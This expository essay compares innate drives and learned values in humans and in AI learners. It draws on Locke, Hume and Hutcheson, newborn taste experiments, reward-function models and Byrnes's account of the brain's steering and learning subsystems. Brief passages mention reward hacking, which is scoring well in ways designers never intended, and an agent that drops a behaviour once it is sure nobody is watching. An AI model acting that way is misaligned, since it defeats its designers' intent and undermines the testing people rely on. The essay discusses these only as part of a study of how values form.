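# Innate drives and learned values in humans and AI systems

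## What it means for values to come before culture

People are born preferring some things to others, and by adulthood they have acquired many more preferences, mostly from the people around them. Philosophers have long asked how the inborn preferences are connected to the later ones, and psychologists and geneticists have made parts of the question testable. It is now also an engineering question, because people build machines that learn, and these machines start with whatever their designers gave them.

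A newborn sucks eagerly at sugar water, but grimaces and pushes out a drop of quinine. Nobody taught her to do either. Seven years later, she catches her cousin peeking at her cards during a game and is furious, because she believes cheating is wrong. She seems to have learned that from other people. Her early reaction to quinine may have nothing to do with her anger at cheating, but if she had been born with no likes or dislikes at all, it is hard to see how anyone could have taught her that cheating is wrong.

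### The terms

Her liking for sweetness is an *innate drive*, an unlearned tendency to seek or avoid certain states. Hunger, pain avoidance and curiosity are the usual examples. Her view of cheating is a *learned value*, a lasting preference acquired through experience. It is also a *cultural value* because she acquired it from other people, through teaching, imitation, approval or shared norms. Many learned values are not cultural. Someone who was once sick after eating prawns may still hate the smell years later, and they learned that aversion from their own experience rather than from other people.

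An *instrumental goal* is something a person pursues only because it helps them get something else. If the girl plays fair only so that her cousins keep inviting her, fair play is an instrumental goal for her, and she will drop it the first time she is sure that nobody is looking. If she would feel bad about cheating even then, she values fair play itself. Both motives can produce the same behavior for years, which makes them hard for psychologists and people who test AI systems to tell apart.

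In machine learning, a *reward function* is the rule that scores what happens to a learner, and the learner uses those scores to learn what to do. A chess program might get one point for a win and none for a loss, and over many games it shifts towards moves that lead to points. We don't need to assume that it enjoys winning. *Pretraining* is the first stage of training a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot), in which the model learns to predict human-written text. "Innate" is an awkward word for a machine, so the general term here for both people and machines is *starting drive*, meaning whatever makes some outcomes count as better before the learner has learned any values.

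### Three senses of "prior"

The claim that drives come before culture can mean that they appear earlier in time, that cultural values causally depend on them, or that they provide a more basic justification. Writers on the subject switch between these meanings, which causes much of the disagreement.

The girl's taste for sugar came years before her view of cheating, but it probably didn't cause that view, since a child who couldn't taste sweetness would presumably learn to play fair just as well. Nor does it justify the view, because liking sugar isn't a reason why cheating is wrong. Her wish to be liked is a more likely cause, if it too is innate, because it would explain why her aunt's frown affected her. But that wish doesn't justify her view either, since her aunt's frown could just as easily have stopped her from writing with her left hand.

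Innate drives can also appear late. Sexual desire arrives in adolescence, after a decade or more of instruction in how to behave, but hardly anyone thinks the instruction causes it. Children learn most of the rules that govern sexual desire before they feel it, yet the desire is a large part of the reason societies have those rules.

### The argument, for people and for machines

The case for thinking that something must precede culture is short.

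1. A learner to whom nothing matters has no reason to take up any lesson.
2. Human beings do take up lessons.
3. So something mattered to them before the lessons.

Something other than earlier teaching has to explain why a child's first lesson had an effect, even if what mattered to the child in later lessons was itself learned.

The argument depends mainly on Premise 1. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a version of this premise in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that reasoning can discover that one thing causes another, but that the discovery cannot concern us "if both the causes and effects be indifferent to us". If the girl is told that cheats have to leave the table, she learns a fact. That fact can affect how she plays only if she minds leaving the table, and no further fact of the same kind will make her mind.

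One objection is that children may simply copy what goes on around them, as wax takes the print of a seal without caring about the seal, and so have values by seven even though nothing mattered to them at the start. A more recent argument helps to show how much of the claim survives this objection. In *Created Already In Motion* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, considered what it takes to draw a conclusion. Someone who believes X, and believes that X implies Y, will conclude Y only if their mind has a working habit of adding Y to its beliefs in such cases. A rock has no such habit, and giving it more premises does not help. Yudkowsky concluded that a mind has to be "created already in motion".

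That seems right, and it rules out the perfectly blank learner. But a built-in tendency to copy would be enough to start a mind learning, and copying need not involve liking or wanting anything. So premise 1 can mean either that a learner needs some unlearned rule for changing itself, or, more strongly, that it needs unlearned preferences. The weaker claim is very hard to deny. People who say that drives come before values usually mean the stronger one, which needs evidence.

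The argument about AI also starts from the premise that what a learner takes from a lesson depends on what already matters to it. If a machine doesn't start with the things that matter to a human baby, the same lessons may not produce the same values. Praise, for example, works on a child who wants approval, but to a program without that desire it is only text, or at best a clue about what the person giving it will do next.

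Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked this out in most detail. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns over a lifetime, and a steering subsystem, which holds the innate drives. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* he asks what a programmer could put in the steering subsystem of a machine built on the same plan. It might hold drives that any general intelligence needs, perhaps including curiosity, other human drives, such as a drive to be kind to one's friends, or drives that no animal has ever had, such as a drive to predict stock prices correctly. Byrnes expects radically non-human motivations by default, unless people work to avoid them. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 12. Two paths forward* he calls it tempting but mistaken to think that raising the machine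 in a loving human family is all that safety requires. In his view, a child brings innate drives to the family's lessons, and the machine may lack those drives.

Nobody has yet built the kind of machine described here. Today's language models learn first from a vast amount of human writing, which is full of people wanting things and judging one another. Whether learning from such writing can substitute for an innate drive is an open question.

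Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, makes the stronger claim that only living agents have motivation of their own, because in them thinking and physically staying alive are a single process. He argues that simulated agents lack this motivation and predicts that they will show faults such as reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers never intended. But a badly written reward function would lead to the same fault, so observing reward hacking does little to support his explanation. The argument about lessons doesn't depend on his claim, and requires only that machines and babies can start from different places.

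### Locke's denial and Locke's concession

Most people remember John Locke's *An essay concerning human understanding* (1689), the classic text on innate values, for denying that moral principles are innate. In the third chapter of Book I, "No Innate Practical Principles", Locke attacks moral nativism. (Nativism is the view that a trait or piece of knowledge is innate and not learned.) His opponents held that God had written certain moral rules on every human mind.

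Locke replied that no moral rule has the general assent we would expect if it were written in the mind at birth. Greeks and Romans left unwanted infants out to die without remorse, though "Parents, preserve and cherish your children" seems as likely as any rule to be innate. He added more lurid cases from travellers' books, several of them about cannibals, which are much less trustworthy. His other main argument, which doesn't rely on such reports, is that anyone may sensibly ask for the reason behind a moral rule, whereas only a fool would ask why a thing cannot both be and not be. Asked why a man must keep his word, a Christian will answer that God requires it, a follower of Thomas Hobbes that the state will punish him otherwise, and one of the ancient philosophers that breaking it is beneath the dignity of a man. People would not need such reasons if they were born knowing the rule.

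Locke conceded that nature has given everyone a desire for happiness and an aversion to misery, and that these are innate practical principles that act on all people constantly, at every age. From our first perceptions, some things are "grateful" to us and others "unwelcome", much as sugar and quinine are to a baby. But he called these "inclinations of the appetite to good, not impressions of truth on the understanding". A baby who spits out quinine does not know anything about how to live. Locke also used the concession to argue against innate moral knowledge. We feel these inclinations constantly, so if we had such knowledge, we should notice it just as constantly, and we don't.

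So Locke held that drives are innate and moral principles are not. He also thought the drives were poor moral guides, because our appetites, left to themselves, would carry us to "the overturning of all morality". Moral laws can restrain them only through rewards and punishments that outweigh the pleasure of breaking the law. This is another way of putting premise 1. A punishment restrains only someone who minds it, so society has to use people's appetites in order to curb them.

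Locke's view of what justifies morality is harder to determine. The Essay puts the true ground of morality in the will and law of God, which would make the desire for happiness a motive for being good, not the reason why good is good. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke*, he also treats ethics as knowledge of what to do to obtain happiness, which makes happiness the purpose of ethics. The two accounts fit together in the Essay because God holds "the power of eternal life and death", so a reader who removes God from the theory has to choose between them.

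Locke also argued that if innate moral principles exist and upbringing blurs them, they should be clearest in the people whom upbringing has affected least, such as children and the illiterate. He thought daily observation showed that they are not. Psychologists have since studied infants more carefully, but Locke's test is less decisive than it looks because an unlearned trait can take years to appear, as teeth do. His warning about memory is more convincing. Adults hold opinions that they cannot remember acquiring, often from "the superstition of a nurse", and conclude that nature put them there. Feeling that we have always held a value is therefore poor evidence that we were born with it.

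### Hutcheson and Hume

Francis Hutcheson, in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), thought Locke's short list of innate inclinations was incomplete. He observed that we resent a partner who cheats us but not a falling beam that causes us an equal loss. He concluded that people have a *moral sense*, a disposition to find some actions pleasing and others hateful before any thought of their own advantage. He specified that this sense involves no innate ideas or knowledge, so that it does not directly contradict Locke.

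The example of the beam cannot show by itself that the moral sense is innate, because adults have had years to learn whom to resent. Hutcheson therefore relied on a general principle about learning, which is the strong reading of premise 1. He argued that custom, education and example can attach our likes and dislikes to new objects but cannot create a new kind of liking. Education can put a man off wholesome meat by persuading him that it will make him ill, because he already knows what being ill is like. But it could not give a man born blind a prejudice in favour of scarlet as a colour. Nor, Hutcheson argued, will repetition alone ever make us like something that leaves us indifferent.

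Hume partly disagreed that values come before culture. He wrote that nothing does more than custom to turn pleasure into pain and pain into pleasure. But his explanation removes some of the disagreement, because the new liking grows out of an older one, our liking for ease. Repetition makes an activity easier, and moderate ease is itself pleasant, sometimes enough to make us enjoy what we disliked at first.

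Hume also had a longer list of innate drives than Locke did. Besides a general appetite for good and aversion to evil, he named benevolence, resentment, love of life and kindness to children as instincts "originally implanted in our natures". He put hunger and lust among the impulses that produce pleasure and pain rather than arise from them, and if he is right, pleasure is only part of what we start with. A hungry man doesn't have to calculate that eating will be pleasant before he wants food, because it is his hunger that makes eating pleasant.

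Hume thought morality needs a starting point that reason alone cannot supply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, he argued that moral distinctions can influence what people do, that reason alone cannot, and that moral distinctions therefore do not come from reason alone. On his view, purely rational beings without feelings, if there are any, could not understand the difference between virtue and vice. This does not quite settle the case of thinking machines. A machine might learn to sort actions into the virtuous and the vicious exactly as people do, but the sorting might still have no influence on what it does.

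Yet Hume did not think that feeling explains everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he held that no amount of praise for heroes could have given people the idea of virtue if they had no suitable sentiments to begin with. But he also held that people had to establish the rules of property and promising by convention. The rules of a card game are surely conventions too. On Hume's view, the girl's anger at her cousin draws on something she was born with, but she had to be told what counts as cheating.

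### What would count against the argument

The clearest counter-evidence would be newborns who have no preferences, or whose preferences are already learned. The second possibility is plausible, since a baby might get used to certain flavours in the womb. Culture could also create values from nothing if repetition alone, without an older pleasure such as Hume's ease, could make people value something they had been indifferent to. Hutcheson ruled this out. And if some learner acquired stable values purely by copying, and acted on them even when that meant giving something up, premise 1 would hold only in its weak reading.

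Martyrs and hunger strikers, whom people often cite as counterexamples, show that a learned value can override an innate drive. This is consistent with the argument that innate drives must come before learned values, because a drive can be needed at the start and still be overridden later. These cases do refute the idea that our drives determine what we will value. How much drives, genes and teaching each contribute to adult values is an empirical question, and the argument would hold whether teaching's share was small or very large.

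The claim could be false for AI even if it is true of humans. If machines with quite different starting drives, or none that anyone can find, learned the same values as people from the same lessons, and kept those values in situations the lessons never covered, the starting point would matter much less than Byrnes fears.

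## Pleasure, pain and the preference for happiness

Locke conceded that everyone is born with a desire for happiness and an aversion to misery. Psychologists can test part of this claim, whether newborns find some things better than others, by giving them a drop of sugar water. But even if newborns like sugar, it doesn't follow that anyone is born wanting to be happy.

### What newborn faces show

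Jacob Steiner, an oral biologist in Jerusalem, ran the best-known experiments. *Taste-acceptance and taste-aversion reflected by behavioral manifestations in man and animals* (Steiner, 1997) describes how he put drops of liquid on the tongues of babies three to ten hours old. After sugar, the babies' faces relaxed, and they sucked and sometimes seemed to smile. Citric acid made them purse their lips, and bitter quinine made them gape. Adults of many backgrounds had made the same faces, and the babies had never eaten anything, so he concluded that the reactions were innate.

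For *Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities and intensities* (1983), researchers filmed 23 newborns tasting water, sugar, quinine and urea (which is also bitter). They scored the tapes double-blind, because an observer who knows that a baby tasted sugar may see a smile that isn't there. Some facial movements followed every liquid, but others consistently followed one particular taste, and stronger solutions produced more of these.

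Diana Rosenstein and Harriet Oster later coded newborns' faces movement by movement. They also saw gaping at quinine and pursed lips at acid, according to *The Relationship Between Infant Facial Expressions and Food Acceptance* (Forestell and Mennella, 2017). When given sugar, babies briefly wrinkled their noses or raised their cheeks, then relaxed and sucked, but Rosenstein and Oster saw no smiles. It is therefore doubtful that newborns smile at sugar, though they do react differently to different tastes.

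Newborns drink more sugar water than plain water, but until they are about two weeks old, they drink a weak sugar solution just as readily when it contains urea, which is bitter. The sugar may hide some of the bitterness, or newborns may be able to grimace at a taste before they can refuse it.

Steiner also tested babies born without most of the forebrain, and they made the same faces. The brainstem can evidently produce these reactions by itself, which makes them more likely to be unlearned but less likely to show what a baby feels. Steiner warned that the words "pleasure" and "displeasure" could mislead here, and suggested "acceptable" and "to be avoided" instead. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett also points out, in *Facial configurations in newborns*, that a baby who wrinkles her nose at a taste is not necessarily disgusted.

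Babies can also learn some preferences in the womb. In *Flavor learning and memory in utero* (Ustun-Elayan, Blissett and colleagues, 2025), pregnant women swallowed about 14 capsules of powdered kale or carrot over three weeks. When their babies smelled both powders at about three weeks old, they made fewer crying faces and more laughing ones at the smell they had been exposed to before birth, even when it was kale. The study included only 32 babies, and the test after birth was of smell rather than taste, but the result fits with findings in older infants. Forestell and Mennella describe infants of four to nine months who ate a bitter cereal. Among breastfed infants 38% gaped, as did 25% of those on ordinary formula, but none of those raised on a formula that itself tastes bitter and sour.

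Familiarity might explain why babies accept tastes they know and reject ones they don't, but it can't explain why Steiner's babies made different faces at acid and quinine. Most likely, babies start with a few unlearned reactions and begin revising them before birth.

### Growing up without pain

Newborns also cry and grimace when a nurse pricks their heel for a blood test. Hospitals often give them sugar first, and *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy* (2025), a review, describes a 24% sugar solution as effective against pain. But Slater and colleagues (2010), in *Oral sucrose as an analgesic drug for procedural pain in newborn infants*, found that babies who had sugar before a heel prick showed less pain in their faces than babies who had water, while the electrical response in their brains was about the same. Either the sugar makes the pain less unpleasant without blocking the signal,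 or it only reduces the facial expression.

A few people are born unable to feel pain, and their injuries show what the drive to avoid it normally prevents. Cox and colleagues (2006), in *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, traced the condition in three families from northern Pakistan to a gene that pain-sensing nerves need in order to fire. The first child they heard of was a ten-year-old street performer who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals. He died before he was fourteen, after jumping off a roof. The researchers examined six other children from these families. All six had badly bitten their lips or tongues in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had broken bones or bone infections that nobody noticed until the children limped.

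But they could feel touch, warmth, cold and pressure, and their parents and teachers thought their intelligence was normal. The older ones had worked out what ought to hurt, and some pretended to be in pain after a football tackle. They had learned the facts about pain and how people in pain behave, but they lacked a reason to stop while doing something harmful.

Instruction can hardly make up for a lack of pain, because people don't notice much of what pain makes them do. In *The Challenge of Pain*, Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall describe an intelligent Canadian student who never felt pain. She didn't shift her weight when standing or turn over in her sleep, as other people do when a joint begins to ache, and nobody had thought to teach her to move this way. Her joints broke down, and she died of infections at 29.

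Even a good warning may not stop people from injuring themselves. The surgeon Paul Brand worked with leprosy patients, who lose feeling in their hands and feet when the disease destroys the nerves. In *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), he and Philip Yancey describe gloves and shoes with sensors that gave a signal when the pressure became dangerous. The patients were adults who knew they were damaging their hands and did not want to lose them, but when they noticed the signal, they often carried on. Brand's team then tried electric shocks to a part of the body that could still feel, and patients switched the device off before doing anything likely to trigger a shock.

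This gives limited support to Hume's point that a fact moves us only if we care about it. Brand's patients did care about their hands, but not enough and not at the right moment. People born unable to feel pain also have many other innate drives. The boy with the knives, for example, presumably liked the crowd or the money. We can learn from his case what happens to someone who lacks one drive, but very little about what a person with none would be like.

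Being unable to feel pain has less effect on what people learn about others. In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger and colleagues (2006) tested twelve people who cannot feel pain. They judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people did. When they watched films of accidents with no facial or vocal signs of pain, they rated the pain lower than other people did and were less upset.

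### Reward as a falling need

If sugar is good and quinine bad, what makes them so? One old answer is that good things are those that meet a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a reward function. Homeostasis is the body's habit of keeping things such as temperature and blood sugar near a *set point*, the level at which it works best. An animal's need, which they call D, is its distance from all its set points together:

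D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the present level of one bodily quantity, h₁* is its set point, and n and m are constants that determine how steeply need rises with distance. The reward for eating or drinking something is the amount by which it reduces need:

reward = D before − D after

Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and a meal adds 20. In the simplest case, where n and m are both 1, need is the distance from 100. A meal takes a hungry animal from 60 to 80, which reduces its need from 40 to 20, so the reward is +20. The same meal takes an animal at 95 to 115, which increases its need from 5 to 15, so the reward is −10, a punishment.

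But this simple version has a flaw. An animal at 75 also earns +20 from the meal, though it is much less hungry than the animal at 60, and rats will in fact work harder for food the longer they have gone without it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make n larger than m, and both larger than 1, so that need grows faster the further the animal is from its set point. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, need in the one-quantity case is the square of the distance:

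| Energy before and after the meal | Reward if n = m = 1 | Reward if n = 4, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 80 | +20 | +1,200 |
| 75 to 95 | +20 | +600 |
| 95 to 115 | −10 | −200 |

The hungrier animal now gets twice as much reward from the same food, though the larger numbers have no meaning in themselves. Under the formula, one need also reduces the reward for meeting another. If the animal at 60 is 40 units short of water as well, its reward for the meal drops from 1,200 to about 610. Keramati and Gutkin cite the finding that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour as an example.

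They also prove that, under this reward function, an animal that maximizes its reward will also stay as close to its set points as it can. The proof requires the animal to discount the future, giving less weight to rewards the later they come. Without discounting, an animal that starved from 100 down to 60 and then ate its way back would lose 40 and gain 40, for the same total as one that stayed at 100 throughout. With discounting, the earlier loss outweighs the later gain, so the animal that starved ends up with less total reward.

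Sugar pleases a baby at once, but food takes time to digest, so the pleasure can't come from the nourishment itself. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that an animal responds to an estimate of what the food will do for it, based on taste and smell, and that evolution or earlier learning supplies the estimate. In one experiment, thirsty animals pecked at a key that put water in their mouths, but not at a key that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. On this view, saccharin is rewarding because it tastes like nourishing food. This would also explain why a newborn likes sweetness before she has ever digested anything, since she wouldn't have to learn the estimate.

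The theory is less able to explain why people keep eating cake when they are full. To account for this, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for very tasty food, regardless of need. That fits the facts but gives up the idea that all reward from food is a fall in need. The theory also explains little about curiosity or the desire for company, for which nobody has found a set point in the blood.

### Liking and wanting

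Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent much of his career showing that enjoying something and trying to get it can occur separately. He uses much the same measure as Steiner did. Rats lick their lips when sugar water enters their mouths and gape at quinine, and Berridge counts these movements. He calls what they measure "liking", and the pull towards a reward "wanting". He uses the quotation marks to leave open what the rat feels.

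Many scientists used to think that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. For *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989), Berridge, Venier and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine-carrying fibres in the forebrains of rats. The rats stopped eating and would have starved surrounded by food. But they licked their lips as much as before when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths, so they still liked sugar even though they no longer did anything to get it.

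Peciña and colleagues (2003) did the reverse in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, studying mice with more dopamine than usual active in their brains. These mice ran to a sweet reward faster and with fewer distractions than other mice, but did not lick their lips any more when they tasted it.

"Liking" seems to depend more on opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals. In *Hedonic hot spot in nucleus accumbens shell*, Peciña and Berridge (2005) injected an opioid-like drug into a spot of about a cubic millimetre in the rat forebrain, and the rats then showed many more signs of liking sugar. Injections just outside the spot made the rats eat more, but they didn't seem to like the food more. Human babies may be similar, since *A new look at some old mechanisms in human newborns* attributes their reactions to sugar to the brain's own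 opioids.

In *Instant transformation of learned repulsion into motivational "wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats to expect a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea whenever a certain lever appeared. The rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies short of salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats hurried over and nibbled at it, though they had not tasted salt since the drugs took effect and had only bad memories of it.

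This fits Keramati and Gutkin's idea that an animal works out what something is worth from its current needs. It is a problem for models in which the animal stores a value and scales it according to need, because scaling a negative value up or down cannot make it positive. It also counts against the view that we want only what we remember enjoying.

Lip-licking may be weak evidence of pleasure, since babies without a forebrain also make such faces. But "wanting" without "liking" is familiar from addicts who crave a drug more and more while saying they enjoy it less.

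### Trained by pleasure or aiming at it

*Psychological hedonism* is the view that the only things people want for their own sake are their own pleasure and freedom from pain. Everything else they want is an instrumental goal. On this view, a mother who gets up at night for her baby does it to avoid the misery of hearing it cry or of feeling guilty. It is a theory about what people do want, not what they should want.

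The theory differs from the much more plausible claim that pleasure and pain train us, though the two are easy to confuse. The seven-year-old who was furious when her cousin peeked at her cards probably came to love the game because early rounds were fun. That doesn't mean she now plays in order to have fun. She is trying to win. Similarly, in Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, reward shapes which actions the animals choose, but in the simplest versions the animals store only a value for each action and have no idea of reward as a thing to pursue.

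Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, made the classic objection to hedonism in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). Our appetites, he wrote, are "towards external things themselves, distinct from the pleasure arising from them". The girl enjoys winning only because she wants to win, so her desire to win can't just be a desire for the pleasure of winning. Hume's hungry man is similar, since his hunger makes the food pleasant.

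Butler's argument is good, but it proves less than he thought. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson reply in *Unto Others* (1998) that the desire for a thing may itself be a means to pleasure. People take up chess or start following a football team because life is more fun if you care who wins. In that case the pleasure still depends on the desire, as Butler said, but a wish for pleasure came before both. And some pleasures don't depend on a desire. A newborn can enjoy sugar on first tasting it, though it can hardly have wanted sugar before.

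A better test is to offer people the pleasure of achieving something without the achievement itself. Suppose a mathematician has worked for twenty years on the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Someone offers her a drug that will give her exactly the feeling of having proved it, along with a false memory of doing so. She would probably refuse. If she wanted only the feeling, she should gladly accept, since the drug would produce it more quickly and reliably than trying to prove the hypothesis.

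A hedonist can answer that the mother refuses because the thought of fooling herself is unpleasant. That may be true, but then she is choosing the future that is more pleasant to think about now, not the one with the most pleasure in it. If hedonism means only that people do what they find most attractive when they choose, it no longer rules out her wanting her baby to be well.

Her refusal is also easy to explain if pleasure has trained her without becoming her aim. Over the years, real proofs have given her the satisfaction of understanding something, so she has learned to value the proofs themselves. She judges the drug by the values she has before taking it. If she took it, she might well want it again. Many people who have never tried heroin believe that it feels wonderful and avoid it because they might want it again.

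Still, we should be careful with what people say about imaginary drugs. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed a similar example by asking students to imagine learning that their lives so far had been a simulation, and whether they would like to leave it. When told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay, compared with 87% when told that they were really in a maximum-security prison. So some of our reluctance to swap reality for pleasure may be reluctance to swap the life we know for any other, and comfort clearly matters a lot. But if only comfort mattered, it is hard to see why anyone would leave a pleasant simulation for a real life they knew nothing about.

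People do sometimes seek pleasure for its own sake. They take painkillers, book massages and eat cake when they are full. But the experiments with newborns show only that babies like some tastes more than others, which doesn't require any idea of happiness. Berridge's rats show that an animal can pursue something it doesn't especially like and ignore something it does like. So if "preference for happiness" means that we are born with likes and dislikes that then train us, the evidence for it is strong. We have much less reason to think that we are born wanting happiness itself, since a child may have to learn about happiness before she can want it. The example of the mathematician also gives us good reason to doubt that happiness is the only thing people want for its own sake, though a hedonist can always suggest another hidden pleasure as the real motive.

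## How learning builds values out of innate reward

Newborns like sugar but have no feelings about ice-cream vans. A few years later, many of them run to the window when they hear a van's jingle, even though the jingle itself isn't food. If our innate likes and dislikes train us, there should be some procedure that turns a liking for sugar into a liking for the jingle, and computer scientists have written down one such procedure.

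### A jingle and an ice cream

The procedure is *temporal-difference learning*. The learner keeps a *value function*, V, which is its own estimate of how much reward will follow from each situation. Whenever it moves from one situation to the next, it corrects the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s') − V(s)]

s is the present situation and s' is the next one. V(s) and V(s') are the learner's current estimates of their values, and r is the reward it gets when it moves from s to s'. The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old V(s). The discount γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes reward count for less the later it comes. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The part in square brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between how good things now look and how good the learner expected them to be.

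Suppose a child hears the jingle (A), then eats an ice cream (B), and the episode ends. The ice cream gives a reward of 1 and the jingle gives none. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let the values of A and B both start at 0.

In the first round, she doesn't yet expect anything from the ice cream that follows the jingle, so A stays at 0. When she eats it, the prediction error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and B rises by half of that, to 0.5. In the second round, the jingle leads to an ice cream she values at 0.5, so the error at A is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and A rises by half of that, to 0.225. Eating the ice cream then raises B to 0.75, so in the third round the error at A is 0 + 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45 again.

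| Round | Jingle (A) | Ice cream (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

As the rounds continue, B approaches 1 and A approaches 0.9. The jingle gives no reward itself and gains value only because it comes before the ice cream. In the same way, the sound of an engine turning into the street could gain value from the jingle, up to 0.81. A long enough chain might lead from sugar to something as remote as money.

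The brain seems to do something similar. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist formerly at Google DeepMind, notes in an Asterisk essay that some dopamine neurons fire in a pattern much like the prediction error. This helps explain why Berridge's rats still liked sugar after losing nearly all their dopamine, since the error is different from the reward.

But the rule can't explain every learned value. As soon as Robinson and Berridge's rats needed salt, they hurried to the lever they had learned to avoid. Under the rule, the lever could have gained value only after they had tasted the salt again and enjoyed it.

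### Setting the reward to zero

Now suppose that the ice cream gives no reward. In the first round, the error at A is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the error at B is also 0. Neither value changes, so every later round repeats the first, and the values of the jingle and the ice cream stay at zero. Changing α or γ makes no difference, because they only multiply zeros.

Without reward, an initial value soon fades. If the ice cream starts at 0.5, its value halves every round, to 0.25, then 0.125 and so on. The jingle gains a little value from it, then fades too. Rewards must also differ for a learner to value one thing over another. If a learner that never stops received a reward of 1 at every step, every situation would be worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and it would have no reason to prefer any of them.

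MuZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess, Go and video games. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Steve Byrnes writes that if its reward function always returned 0, it would produce random outputs forever. He adds that it "won't start fighting for justice".

So a learner of this kind needs reward before it can form values. But a reward can start late and still shape them. If the ice cream were tasteless for the first hundred rounds and then became delicious, values would start to form in round 101. Sexual desire, similarly, arrives in adolescence and can still shape what people value. Nor does being caused by reward justify a value, since the same rule would teach a child to value a jingle that led her to sweet-tasting poison.

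The result also assumes that the learner acquires values only through this rule. A learner that copied other people's choices could end up behaving as if it had values without any reward, so a built-in tendency to copy remains a possible exception, as it was for premise 1. The result also assumes that the reward isn't itself learned. The example assigns a reward of 1 to the ice cream. In a person, that number might come from a drop in a bodily need, as Keramati and Gutkin propose. But much of what rewards adults, such as praise from a boss, must involve learning, and that learning, like a child's first lesson, has to start from something unlearned.

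The child also has to tell the jingle from the traffic before she can give it a value, and the rule doesn't explain how she learned to do that. It doesn't explain why she runs to the window either, because V is only an estimate. She needs another rule for choosing actions that lead to higher estimates.

### Two parts of the brain

Byrnes thinks people are learners of roughly this kind, and that the reward and the learning come from different parts of the brain. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he assigns more than 90% of the human brain to the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex (the folded outer layer), the striatum, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. The rest is the steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which lie deep in the brain and at its base.

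"Learning" here means learning from scratch. According to *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. "Learning from scratch" in the brain*, the cortex is as useless to a newborn as an empty memory, and becomes useful only as it learns. Genes don't determine what the cortex learns, but they do determine its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and how fast each area learns, so it isn't a blank slate.

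The steering subsystem supplies the r in the rule, along with many other training signals. Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that lists which form each state requires, because it consists of many specific instructions with no general principle behind them. For example, the subsystem produces goosebumps when the body is cold, and when the body is short of food, it produces hunger and starts rewarding the cortex for getting food. According to Byrnes, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status largely because their steering subsystems reward different things, though he admits this is oversimplified.

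The innate and learning subsystems each need their own sensory processing. For example, a mouse runs away when a dark shape expands above it, because the shape is often a bird swooping down. Genes can connect a simple detector in the brainstem to the circuit for running away, but they can't connect the visual cortex to that circuit in the same way, because nobody could predict which of its cells, if any, will come to respond to dark shapes.

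Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals, such as getting out of debt. The steering subsystem has no concept of debt, so this goal comes from innate drives interacting with what the cortex has learned. But he insists that the motivation always comes from the steering subsystem in the end. Jeff Hawkins, a brain researcher with a similar two-part theory, seems to disagree. He describes "us" as an intelligent model of the world in the cortex, hoping for a better future but trapped in a body controlled by a brutish old brain. Yet Hawkins also holds that this model has no goals or values by itself. Byrnes replies that it could then hardly be hoping for anything, which seems fair.

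### The evidence for the division

If Byrnes is right, anything useful a baby does without having learned it must come from the steering subsystem. Steiner's findings fit this well, since newborns born without most of the forebrain still gaped at quinine. Byrnes also cites researchers who conclude that the cortex does not control eye, face or limb movements at birth and gains control gradually over the first year and beyond.

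But he says himself that evidence from babies is easy to misread. Well-known books report that newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, but some researchers think babies do this in response to anything interesting, including flashing lights and bursts of music. Older babies' behavior is even harder to interpret, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn.

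Two other arguments concern the brain's wiring. Areas of the cortex that deal with vision, language and planning look similar, which would make sense if they all run much the same learning procedure on different inputs. Some of the wiring also seems random in its details. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, and it is hard to see how a genome holding less than a gigabyte of information could specify every connection to them. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a comparable structure. If the connections are random, the rest of the brain has to learn what their signals mean before it can use them.

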